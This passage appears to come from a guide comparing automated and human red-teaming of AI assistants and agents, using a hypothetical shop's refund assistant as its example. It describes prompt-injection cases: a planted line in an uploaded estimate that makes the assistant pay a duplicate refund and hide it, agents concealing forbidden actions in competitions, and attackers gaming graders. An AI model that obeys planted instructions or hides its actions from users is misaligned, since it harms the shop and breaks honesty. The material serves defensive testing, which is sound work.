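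A fixed test can make a model look safer than it is, as the results for GPT-5 Mini show. A standard attack from a public benchmark never succeeded against the model, with or without a defence. An automated search that adapted to the model's responses succeeded on 75% of the same tasks when the model had no defence, and on 47% to 81% when it had one of seven defences. Successful searches typically needed 38 to 110 queries.

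The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, who didn't know which models they were attacking or whether a defence was active. The contest and the automated search shared 29 scenarios, each pairing a model with a defence.

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All contest participants together | 100% |
| Best individual who tried every scenario | 75% |
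| Automated search, up to 800 queries per scenario | 69% |

The best individual beat the automated search by about two scenarios, and the two other people who tried all 29 scenarios did worse than the search. The contest therefore shows that a crowd beats a program, but not that a typical human expert does. The comparison also favored the crowd, because a scenario counted for the crowd if any participant broke it, while the search had a single run. Nasr and colleagues expect several independent runs to improve the search considerably, since its results vary a lot from run to run.

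A company that hires one consultant should therefore expect results closer to the second row of the table than to the first. To get the advantage of a crowd, it needs several testers who work separately and think differently.

The contest is also a poor measure of how well the defences worked. For five of the six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard, a filter that tries to detect injected instructions, than without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped attackers, so the difference more likely arose because different people attacked the two versions or because participants had improved by the time they tried the protected one. Nasr and colleagues warn that beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly can lower the average human success rate, which makes it hard to compare with a program's.

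### Current models as attackers

For their main comparison, Wallace and colleagues used newer models as attackers. They took scenarios from the public prompt injection contest in which Claude Opus 4.5 had done well, removed the human-written attacks, and had the models write new ones against GPT-5.1. The attacks were hidden in data that an agent reads through its tools, so the results don't necessarily apply to harmful questions in a chat.

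With one attack per scenario and no chance to test it on the target, GPT-5.5 succeeded about as often on average as the human contestants. It did clearly better when it could try its attacks on the target first. GPT-Red did better still. OpenAI had trained it for this purpose with roughly as much computing power as it uses for the later stages of training its production models. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and people on 13%.

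That gap probably overstates the difference in ability. The announcement counts scenarios, while the paper refers to an average attack success rate. If the 13% is an average over single submissions, it includes the early failures of beginners, whereas GPT-Red could improve each attack against the target before submitting it. GPT-Red had also practised on a range of OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI ran the test itself, on its own copy of the contest, and has an interest in showing that its training method works. Wallace and colleagues state in a footnote that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than human red-teamers in general.

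The GPT-5.5 result matters more to most companies because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use. GPT-5.5, an ordinary commercial model with no special training, matched the average contestant in one try. In a separate test on ten data-theft tasks, it found about as many of the easy attacks as GPT-Red but stalled on the hard ones. A test suite that uses a current model as its attacker might therefore find the shop's easiest weaknesses quickly but miss the difficult ones.

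These results make the 2024 comparison a poor guide to what automated attackers can do now, but they don't reverse its findings for every kind of failure. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn conversations and on requests for harmful content, the areas Li and colleagues tested.

### Fixed prompts, red-teamers and ordinary users

All of these studies measured deliberate attacks. NIST (2025) also included ordinary use in the pilot of its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), published as AI 700-2. The pilot tested applications for three tasks: describing TV series without giving away the plot, planning meals and planning trips. NIST tested each application in three ways. In "model testing", it sent a few prompts it had written in advance. In red-teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people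 used it as they normally would.

NIST then combined the judgements of trained annotators with the testers' answers to a questionnaire. The table shows NIST's example risk scores, which range from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Human red-teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
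| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST cautions against comparing the applications with one another because each did a different task. However, the highest score came from a different method in each row. A company that used only one method would have got an unusually favourable picture of at least one application.

The TV guide's score for ordinary use was high because of the testers' questionnaire answers, which came to 5.00. The expert annotators who read the conversations gave it 3.58, slightly less than for red-teaming. Something about the application evidently bothered its users more than it bothered the annotators, and no attack suite would have picked this up.

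The meal planner's result shows that a few well-chosen prompts can be revealing. NIST sent the planner eight messages about food for a barbecue, including requests to allow for coeliac disease and a nut allergy, and one that asked for the meat to be as raw as possible. These are everyday requests, but a wrong answer could have serious consequences. The scores come from a pilot too small to rank the methods, with only three prompts for the TV guide and five for the trip planner. NIST's automated arm also had no adaptive attacker, so the pilot compared human testers against a small benchmark.

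NIST counted both giving out prohibited information and withholding permitted information as rule violations. An attack suite normally tests only for the first. If the shop made its assistant so cautious that it refused legitimate refunds, the suite's results would improve while customers got worse service.

### Volume, cost and repeatability

The clearest advantage of automated tools is volume. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes automated and human red-teaming as complementary, because programs can produce very large numbers of attacks while people are better at thinking of inputs that real users might send.

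Human attacks cost far more than automated ones. In the 2024 study, one person's first attempts at all 240 requests could take up to 120 hours for a single defence, before any second attempts or reviews. Li and colleagues estimate that human red-teaming cost orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks, and note that a comparison with equal budgets might have ended differently. Contests can be cheaper per participant. Nasr and colleagues offered $14,600 in prizes to the seven leaders, plus $200 for the shortest successful attack in each challenge. These figures exclude the cost of building the platform and judging disputes.

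However, the price per attack can mislead because it leaves out the time employees spend on false alarms. The shop could instead compare the cost per confirmed fault, including that time. It should count faults that matter, since 50 versions of the same trick can easily inflate a program's total.

Automated tests are also easier to repeat than human ones, but only stored prompts repeat exactly. An attacker that adapts may take a different route each time, so Wallace and colleagues ran each attacker three times on the data-theft tasks and reported the range. Human testers vary at least as much, and a tester who repeats a test already knows the application.

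A company can repeat people's attacks if it saves them. Li and colleagues released 537 successful attack conversations, containing 2,912 messages. Whole conversations are harder to replay than single messages because a new version of the application may answer the opening message differently, and the tester's next message then no longer makes sense. A program that knows the attack's goal and general approach could adapt the later messages.

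Replayed attacks also become less useful as evidence over time. When Wallace and colleagues sent the contest's human attacks to GPT-5.6, none succeeded, although the grader wrongly marked one as a success. GPT-Red, which could write new attacks for the same scenarios, still succeeded in some of its attempts, though fewer than 4%. Replaying the old attacks could show whether known weaknesses had returned, but not what a person could find by attacking GPT-5.6 directly.

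### New kinds of failure

Human testers can notice problems that nobody asked them to look for. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes how red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech features found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. An automated test suite could have detected this only if somebody had anticipated the failure and built a grader that could compare voices.

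Automated attackers used to be weak even at finding new ways to reach a known goal, but they can now find some. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, a post from the GPT-4 period, reports that they tended either to repeat familiar strategies or to invent new ones that didn't work. In early experiments by Wallace and colleagues, an attacker trained against only one target also settled on a narrow set of tricks. Training against many targets made its attacks more varied. An early version of GPT-Red then discovered a type of prompt injection that was new at the time and that another research group found independently.

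Automated tools are less able to decide what is worth attacking. In all the direct comparisons above, the organisers set the goals in advance, which removed the part of the work where people probably have the greatest advantage. Wallace and colleagues note in a footnote that people may find new scenarios and new classes of attack that GPT-Red may not. For the shop, a tester might wonder what happens if a customer asks for a refund in the middle of changing their address. A program can then try that idea in hundreds of ways.

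*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which presents eight lessons from Microsoft, also treats red-teaming as going beyond model benchmarks and imitating real attacks on whole systems. It draws on more products than any study above, and it acknowledges reasons to doubt how well current red-teaming works. But it describes Microsoft's own work, and Microsoft also develops PyRIT. Its case studies are useful accounts of practice, but they aren't a controlled comparison of people with software.

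### Expertise, languages and the judgement of harm

Li and colleagues also tested a model from which researchers had tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge. Their red-teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and found it difficult to recover that knowledge within 30 minutes, so they got 240 hours in total for 43 questions. Their success rate was about 26 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined, but lower than their own rate against any of the other four defences. Li and colleagues suspect that specialists would have done better.

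Skill at attacking models is thus different from knowledge of the subject. The shop might get more from an hour with the employee who handles refund disputes than from a day with a jailbreak expert who has never seen the refund rules. Language models are trained on text about most subjects, which may help an automated attacker with general chemistry or law, but the attacker won't have information about how the shop's own customers cheat unless somebody provides it.

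The comparisons provide little evidence about languages other than English. All of Scale AI's red-teamers were native English speakers from the United States or Canada. A program can write attacks in dozens of languages at almost no extra cost, so it can be used to look for languages in which an application's safeguards are weak. A fluent speaker would still have to check whether the attacks resemble what customers write.

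People are also needed to judge harm, though they are not always sure of their verdicts. In NIST's pilot, annotators judged whether an application had broken its rules. They couldn't tell in 111 of 741 answers (15%), counted before NIST calibrated the results. The rules, such as not revealing the plot of a TV series, were simpler than a rule against "harmful" advice.

An attacking program rewarded by an imperfect grader may exploit faults in the grader instead of finding faults in the target. One of Nasr and colleagues' attackers learned to get a high score by repeating a string many times, although this revealed nothing about the defence. In one of Wallace and colleagues' training tasks, the model had to avoid emojis and other symbols, and an attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic check reported as a violation. A human tester would probably recognise this as a mistake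 in the test. However, a company that pays testers a bonus for every success the grader accepts may give them the same incentive to exploit its faults.

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should support human judgement, partly because red-teaming still has no standard measure of success. It compares the push to automate with what happened in content moderation, where people review harmful material for online platforms, and addresses testers' well-being as well as their expertise. Software that removes obvious refusals would let testers focus on unclear cases. It could also leave them reading the worst material all day, so a company should monitor how the work changes for the testers who remain.

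### Do they find the same failures?

The 2024 study suggests that people and programs find different failures, so a company may miss some if it uses only the cheaper method. CYGNET appeared to withstand automated attacks better than RR, yet people broke it more often, in 70% of cases compared with 52%. Automated attacks also had more trouble than people did in producing some kinds of harm, such as harassment and bullying. A company that chose between the two models using automated results would have picked the one that people broke more often.

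The crowd broke all 29 of the shared scenarios in Nasr and colleagues' study, while the search broke 20. On Crucible, by contrast, users with scripts were the only ones to solve two of the 30 challenges. Only about four users tried one of those two manually, but about 17 tried the other, and all of them failed.

The overlap between the failures that automated tools and human red teams find may be growing as attacker models improve. GPT-5.6 was trained on automated attacks from GPT-Red and then resisted the human attacks from the contest, which would make sense if both kinds of attack exploited many of the same weaknesses. This is only indirect evidence, because GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in many other ways.

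A company can measure the overlap on its own application. Suppose the shop's suite finds six separate faults and two employees, working without seeing the suite's results, find five, with three faults on both lists. Together they have found eight. Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of an animal population from two such samples:

estimated total = (faults the suite found × faults people found) / faults both found

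For the shop, this gives 6 × 5 / 3 = 10, which suggests that about two faults remain undiscovered. If the lists shared only one fault, they would contain ten different faults and the estimate would be 30, so 20 would remain.

With numbers this small, the estimate is very rough. It also assumes that every fault is equally easy to find and that the two methods find faults independently. In practice, both methods tend to find the easy faults first, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Someone also has to decide which successful attacks count as the same fault. If a test suite sends the assistant 20 different stories about a damaged kettle and gets a second refund each time, the shop should record a single fault, the missing limit in the payment code.

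## How do the results change when the application can use tools?

The missing limit in the shop's payment code matters only because the assistant can issue refunds. An agent can send money, change an address or delete a file and still write a reply that looks normal, so testers have to check its actions as well as its replies. Testers also have more ways to attack an agent, because it reads documents, emails and web pages that strangers can write. Newer models resist such attacks much better than 2024 models did, but every model in the two large public competitions was successfully attacked at least once.

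### From an uploaded document to a refund

Suppose the shop lets customers upload documents about damaged goods. A customer has already received a legitimate 90-euro refund for a dented kettle that cost 95 euros. The customer now uploads a repair estimate containing an instruction for the assistant to pay the refund again and not mention the payment, then asks whether the file has arrived. The shop's code adds the estimate's text to the model's input. The model calls the "pay refund" tool, and the payment code accepts the call because 90 euros is below the limit for a single refund. The assistant replies, "Thanks, I've added the estimate to your order."

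| Record | What it contains after the attack | What a check of this record can show |
|---|---|---|
| Final reply | Thanks for the estimate | Nothing unusual |
| Model's input | The estimate, including the planted line | An attack reached the model, with or without effect |
| Tool-call log | A call to "pay refund" for 90 euros, just after the model read the file | The assistant tried to pay |
| Payment ledger | Two refunds of 90 euros on a 95-euro order | The shop lost money |

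A grader that reads only the reply would mark this test as passed, while a check of the ledger would mark it as failed. The tool-call log helps to explain the loss because it shows that the assistant paid right after reading the file, although the customer had asked only whether the file had arrived. The log also shows failed attempts. If the amount in the planted line had been 500 euros, the payment code would have rejected the call and the ledger would look normal, but the shop would still want to know that the assistant had tried. But a check that searches the log only for "pay refund" would miss money that left through a different tool, such as one for store credit.

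*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a public competition in late 2025 that shows how often a normal-looking reply can hide a harmful action. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and a language model judged whether the final reply concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the forbidden action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply concealed the action in roughly half of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5 took the forbidden action far less often, and its reply concealed the action in about a quarter of those cases. Contestants had to aim for concealment, so attackers who don't care about discovery would probably leave more signs, although someone stealing refunds has good reason to avoid discovery.

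Testers also need a separate check for each kind of attack goal. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that no single grader covers every possible goal of an indirect injection, which could be as mild as getting a reply in the wrong language. One grader for abusive text can mark thousands of jailbreak tests, but the shop's refund check can't show whether the assistant obeyed a planted line telling it to change a delivery address.

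### Grading from traces

A trace is a time-ordered record of an agent's run, including its model calls, tool calls and errors. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* explains how the suite can give its grader a summary of the trace along with the reply. The grader can then detect when an agent gave a safe answer after taking unsafe steps.

This works only if the application produces the records. The shop's developers would probably have to add code that logs every tool call with its arguments. Promptfoo also lets users filter the trace by step name, and a filter that is too narrow can hide the refund from the grader.

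When a user turns on tracing for red-teaming, Promptfoo by default also sends the trace summary to the attacker model, if the chosen strategy can use it. In one of Promptfoo's tests, the attacker could see from the traces that the application filtered content before checking the user's access rights, and could plan around this. An attack success rate from such a run therefore measures an attacker who knows more than a customer would, and a report should state whether the attacker had the traces. For a first test from an outsider's position, Promptfoo recommends giving the traces only to the grader.

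Promptfoo can also turn a discovered fault into a permanent test. In its example, a support agent pays a refund without confirming who owns the account, and the new test fails if the agent calls the refund tool for that order again. The test is exact and takes little effort, but it is narrow, because an agent that made the same mistake on another order would pass. A rule that refunds on an order may not exceed its price would cover every order in the test ledger.

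### NIST's agent-hijacking tests

In January 2025, NIST published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The post, which NIST updated that December, shows how much the result of an agent test depends on who wrote the attacks. Agent hijacking is indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take unintended, harmful actions.

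CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test environment from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and banking. Each scenario combines a legitimate task from the user with a malicious task in the data the agent reads along the way. The agent counts as hijacked if it completes the malicious task, regardless of what it tells the user.

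The target was an agent built on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which had been among the most resistant models in AgentDojo. CAISI first corrected errors in the existing scenarios and added three harms they lacked: running a program from an untrusted web address, sending out a user's files in bulk, and emailing personalised phishing messages to everyone the user was due to meet. Attacks often succeeded for all three.

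CAISI and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of user tasks in the office workspace and tested them on the rest, so the results can't come from tailoring the attacks to the test tasks. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and a company that had used only existing attacks would have concluded that the agent resisted about nine in ten. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the application.

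CAISI also examined five malicious tasks separately. They included sending a harmless email to a stranger, running a malicious script, and stealing and deleting a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the rate varied widely by task. The script attack often succeeded and could give an attacker control of the computer. The ransom attack succeeded much less often, but a success would do serious damage.

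For the same reason, the shop should report improper refunds separately from harmless changes to a reply. If it fixed only the harmless changes, its overall rate would fall, but it would lose as much money as before.

Finally, CAISI tried each attack 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. It presumably rose no further because some attacks almost never worked. Most agent tests at the time tried each attack only once.

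These percentages are now mainly of historical interest. In the late-2025 competition, 0.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, which was released about a year after the tested model, and Anthropic reports 0.2% for single attacks on Opus 5. The tests differ too much to measure the improvement exactly, but resistance has clearly improved. The finding about tailored attacks still holds, since Nasr and colleagues later saw the same pattern with GPT-5 Mini, which resisted every standard attack but often failed against attacks found by adaptive search.

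### Two public competitions

The security company Gray Swan hosted both competitions on its online platform, with support from government institutes and large AI developers. Participants in the earlier 2025 competition could type attacks into a chat or plant them in data. The later competition, held in late 2025 and described in the 2026 paper, allowed only planted attacks.

| | 2025 competition | Competition in the 2026 paper |
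|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| What counted as success | The agent broke one of its rules | A harmful action, in most scenarios with a reply that concealed it |

According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, planted attacks in the 2025 competition succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. When the goal was to make the agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The scenarios and participants differed between the two methods, so the entry point may not explain the whole difference. But the result is a strong reason for the shop to test uploads and delivery notes as well as chat messages.

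In the later competition, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and broke even the most resistant model, Opus 4.5, in 13 of them.

Attacks on Gemini succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and 8.9% of the time when it called tools directly, as the shop's assistant does. Across all models, however, attacks succeeded most often in tool-calling scenarios (4.8%) and least often in coding scenarios (2.5%). The organisers suspect that the coding rate was lower because those scenarios came from real transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training. If so, coding agents may look safer partly because of how the test was built.

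A more capable model isn't necessarily more resistant to attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all 13 models, capability and vulnerability were only weakly correlated, and the correlation was not statistically significant. The 2025 competition also showed little relationship between them. In both sets of results, models from the same developer tended to behave alike, which suggests that training methods matter more than general ability.

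The later competition gave attackers some unrealistic advantages. They could see the conversation they were inserting the attack into, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. The organisers also asked model providers to switch off any filters they normally add. The organisers therefore describe the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents were to single-turn attacks.

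That description overstates how well the models resist attacks, because the average includes beginners' failures and a skilled participant could easily have done better. The rules also allowed only one turn, so the competition didn't test attacks that build trust over a longer conversation.

### What human attacks added to automated tests

Competitions produce attacks that the makers of automated suites hadn't thought of, and the suites can then use them. When the organisers reused 4,700 attacks from the 2025 competition, most models broke nearly every targeted rule within 10 to 100 attempts. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which hadn't been in the competition.

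CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that competitions can show what dedicated attackers will find when models already resist known, fixed attacks. CAISI contributed to the later competition's analysis methods and receives its data, which it plans to use in its own security tests. It also sees the results as a way for companies to compare models they might use in agents.

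One person's idea can matter more than many variations. In the later competition, one participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Once a toolmaker has such a template, a test suite can try it in every part of an application with almost no extra effort.

To test how well attacks transferred between models, the organisers reran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. The exact percentages for the Opus attacks are uncertain because there were only 44 of them, but the organisers saw the same tendency across most models.

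A strong model may therefore score very well on a suite whose attacks were developed on weak models, without being seriously tested. The organisers' benchmark has this problem, because most of its attacks were developed on less resistant models. Its attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model seems harder to hijack, but nobody in this test wrote new attacks for it. CAISI's 11% figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet also came from existing attacks.

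Some successful attacks also failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model. So if the shop changes its assistant's instructions and replays an old attack only once, the attack could fail by chance even if the change fixed nothing. The shop should replay the attack several times on both the old and new versions.

Gray Swan has continued the series. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week contest with prizes for planted attacks on production agents, which include the software that normally surrounds the model. This contest could address a major limitation of the earlier results, which came from models in simulated settings without their usual filters.

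### Trained attackers for browser agents

OpenAI has trained a model to find attacks on the agent in Atlas, its web browser. The agent can read pages, click and type on a user's behalf, so someone could plant an instruction for it in almost any website or email. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the model works.

OpenAI trains its attacker through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attacks. The attacker proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against the injection and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to improve the injection, and can repeat the process several times before choosing a final version. Access to the agent's full reasoning gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over outsiders, who can't see it.

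OpenAI reports that the attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks with tens or even hundreds of steps. The attacker also found strategies that hadn't appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office message, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

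OpenAI used the discovered attacks to train a new version of the agent, which it released to all Atlas users. But the announcement gives no success rates before or after the training, so readers can't tell how much safer the agent became. OpenAI also doesn't report how much time or computing power its human testers and its attacker each had. It expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

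GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, takes this approach further. OpenAI trained it alongside several defending models, so that the attacker and the defenders improved together. Its test scenarios include fraudulent payment instructions, theft of cloud-service passwords and switching off two-factor authentication (The Hacker News, 2026). OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it trained with GPT-Red's help, failed one sixth as often as GPT-5.5, a model from four months earlier, on OpenAI's hardest direct prompt injection benchmark.

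A sixfold reduction could mean a fall from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%, so we can't tell from it how often the newer model still fails. The benchmark also covers direct injection, whereas Atlas mainly faces planted instructions. The test in which GPT-Red wrote new planted attacks against GPT-5.6 is better evidence for agents. Fewer than 4% of those attempts succeeded, though OpenAI ran that test too.

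Few companies could afford to train an attacker like this, but the shop can copy part of the method. It can run an ordinary attacker model against a test copy of the assistant and give the attacker the tool-call log after each attempt, as Promptfoo does with traces.

### OWASP's list for agents

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, separately from the Top 10 for LLM applications. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) explain in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project had already covered excessive agency but wanted to examine agent security in more depth. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 people contributed, and the reviewers included representatives of NIST and the European Commission. A NIST specialist's praise for the list in the announcement is one reviewer's opinion, not an endorsement by the agency.

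The examples and the judgements about testing in the table are not OWASP's.

| Risk | Example at the shop | What has to be present | Can current suites test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | The planted line in the repair estimate | A place to plant data | Yes, for the attacks tried |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | A second refund for the kettle | Working test tools | Yes, with a log or ledger check |
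| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The assistant opens orders with an employee's access rights | Accounts with realistic rights | Partly |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A supplier's parcel-tracking tool starts collecting addresses | Outside tools or components | Partly, but mostly by inspection |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | None, unless the assistant can run code | An agent that runs code | Yes, on an isolated computer |
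| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | A false note about a customer affects later decisions | Stored memory or documents | Partly |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | A forged message from a warehouse agent confirms a return | At least two agents | Only with the connected agents |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One wrong stock figure triggers cancellations, refunds and emails | Several connected agents or systems | Poorly |
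| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | An employee approves a refund because the assistant's summary is convincing | People who rely on the agent | Poorly |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | The assistant repeatedly acts against the shop's interests while appearing to work normally | Enough time and access to observe it | Poorly |

Promptfoo has a preset for this list and presents it as testing all ten risks. The shop's assistant doesn't work with any other agents, so a pass on insecure communication between agents would mean nothing, and the report should mark that risk as not applicable. If the shop later added a warehouse agent, it would need to connect both agents in a test copy and try sending forged messages between them.

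Cascading failures are hard to test even with two agents. According to SC Media, OWASP describes them as small faults that grow into system-wide damage, with symptoms such as rapid spread and effects on other customers. A test copy with a few invented orders leaves little room for such a fault to spread. The shop would have to connect copies of its stock, payment and email systems, introduce an error and measure how far it spreads before something stops it.

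Promptfoo's memory-poisoning test gives the agent something to remember, sends a message designed to corrupt that memory, and then sends a question that depends on the original. This can detect an agent that accepts false information immediately, but it may miss a planted memory that has no effect until a particular order arrives weeks later. To catch that, the shop would have to inspect the stored memory, or keep using the same test customer for longer and check the agent's actions as well as its answers.

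Microsoft describes the list as covering agents that use "real identities, data access, and tools". In test copies, developers often give the agent one account that can do everything, so the test can't show whether the agent would use an employee's rights for a customer's request. The shop should reproduce its actual roles with test accounts and check the logs to see which account the agent used.

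Sotiropoulos and his co-authors insist in their post that the risks aren't theoretical. They name an incident for six of the ten, including one in which hidden prompts turned an assistant into a tool for stealing data. They name none for insecure communication, cascading failures or human trust, which are also among the risks that automated tests cover least well. Testers therefore have fewer examples of these risks to work from, though that doesn't make the risks unimportant.

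The post also announces an "Agentic Adoption Challenge" that offers participating organisations recognition and certification, although OWASP has long said that it doesn't certify products. The post doesn't explain what a certificate would cover, so a customer who sees one should ask what OWASP examined.

A scorecard for the agentic list can also include passes based on no evidence. Bernstein's *OWASP ASI01-10 detector pack*, the documentation of a little-known tool, states that a check passes if it receives none of the data it needs. A user who supplies only two kinds of data can therefore get eight passes out of ten. For human-agent trust exploitation, the tool checks whether an action appears in the audit log, which doesn't show whether the agent misled an employee. To interpret such a scorecard, a reader needs to know what data each check examined.

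## How should automated and human testing be combined in production?

The shop can run automated attacks every day but can afford expert testers only occasionally, so it should use the testers to find problems the automated attacks miss, then turn their findings into automated tests. The programme below applies this approach to the support assistant, from design to live service.

### From design to launch

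Testing can start before the assistant is built. A developer and a security reviewer list every tool, the account it uses, everyone who can write text the model will read, and every place the model's output goes. Attacks through the chat can't show whether an account has unnecessary rights or whether a staff page treats replies as code, so the shop needs this review however many attacks it runs later.

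The developers then test the tools without the model. OWASP's *AI security testing*, part of its AI Exchange guide, recommends sending crafted tool calls directly to the code that should check them, because prompt injection can defeat a rule that exists only in the model's instructions. In the kettle example, a short script would request two refunds of 90 euros and check that the payment code rejects the second. The script costs almost nothing to run, gives the same result every time, and would have found the missing limit before anyone wrote an attack.

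Once the assistant works, a small set of tests runs on every change, even a one-word change to its instructions. The set contains the tool-call scripts, every attack that has worked before, and 300 ordinary requests, including legitimate refunds and questions about the 30-day return period. Without the ordinary requests, the developers could improve the attack results by making the assistant refuse everything.

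OWASP recommends pairing each attack with its own detection method where possible and sending the attack through the same filters as in production. The model version, instructions, tools and permissions should also match those in production. A failed tool-call script should block the release. The other tests depend on the model's variable replies, so the shop repeats them and compares success rates with the previous version's.

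Before launch, the shop runs a larger automated test and a human exercise. Two outside testers work separately for two days each, and the employee who handles refund disputes joins for one day. One consultant wouldn't be enough, judging by Nasr and colleagues' contest, where only the crowd as a whole clearly beat the automated search. The testers don't see the suite's results until they finish, so the shop can use the overlap in findings to estimate how many faults remain. They can also plant attacks in delivery notes and uploaded files, because planted attacks succeeded far more often than typed ones in the 2025 agent competition.

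### What a fixed budget can establish

Suppose the shop can run 5,000 automated attacks, have people review 400 responses, and use ten days of expert time before launch. If each attack is one conversation and each goal gets five conversations, the shop can test 1,000 goals. A model drafts most of the goals from the shop's rules, and employees remove any that the rules allow.

| Budget | Use | What it can establish |
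|---|---|---|
| 4,000 attacks | 800 goals that the developers can see: 300 for refund abuse, 500 for planted instructions and leaks | Faults to repair |
| 1,000 attacks | 200 held-out goals, run after the repairs: 100 for refund abuse, 50 for planted instructions, 50 for leaks | How the repaired version handles goals that nobody tuned it to resist |
| 400 reviews | Responses that a grader judged from text | How often the grader is wrong |
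| 2 expert days | Design review | Missing limits, unnecessary rights and unsafe uses of the output |
| 5 expert days | Human attacks | That certain faults exist, but not how common they are |
| 1 expert day | An exercise in which staff face 50 fraudulent refunds in the test copy | Whether staff notice, stop the assistant and trace the money |
| 1 expert day | Turning human findings into automated tests | That each test detects the original fault |
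| 1 expert day | Attacking the repaired version by hand | Whether a small change to an attack gets round the repair |

If none of the 100 held-out refund goals succeeds, the upper 95% confidence bound on the share of similar goals that would succeed within five conversations is about 3%. This assumes the goals are independent. If the model has written 100 variations on ten tricks, the shop has effectively tested about ten goals, and the bound is closer to 26%. The employees should therefore check that the goals differ before they pay for more.

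The ledger shows whether each of the 2,000 refund attacks succeeded, so the reviewers can concentrate on the other 3,000. If the text grader flags 100 of those, the reviewers read all 100 and a random 240 of the 2,900 passes, and a second person rereads 60 responses to measure disagreement. Even if they find no missed failures among the 240 passes, there could still be about 35 among all 2,900, so the sample can reveal a poor grader but can't show that nothing leaked. The shop can also check for leaked addresses by searching every reply for the test customers' details, which uses none of the 400 reviews.

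If the budget shrank, the shop should first cut attacks on the 800 visible goals. The first few hundred will probably find most of the easy faults, and later ones will often find the same faults again. The shop should cut the design review last, since no number of attacks can replace it.

### How a human finding becomes a permanent test

Suppose a tester is changing the delivery address on an order and writes, "Send it to the same place as my sister's order." The assistant looks up the sister's order and reads out her address. The shop saves the conversation, the version of the assistant and the test data, then replays the attack 20 times from the same starting point. The address leaks in six of the 20 replays, or 30%.

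The new test should check for any address from another customer's order, in the reply or in a tool call, because a check for the sister's address alone would miss the same leak on another order. The shop stores the tester's exact messages and a short description of the approach. If a later version answers the first message differently, an attacker model can use the description to continue the conversation. The developers then run the test on the old version and confirm that it fails, which shows that it can detect the original leak.

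The number of replays needed to check a repair depends on how often the attack used to work. If its old success rate was p, the chance of n failures in a row without any repair is (1 − p)^n. To bring that chance below 5%, the shop needs:

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

For the 30% leak, nine clean replays are enough. An attack that worked only 5% of the time would need 59.

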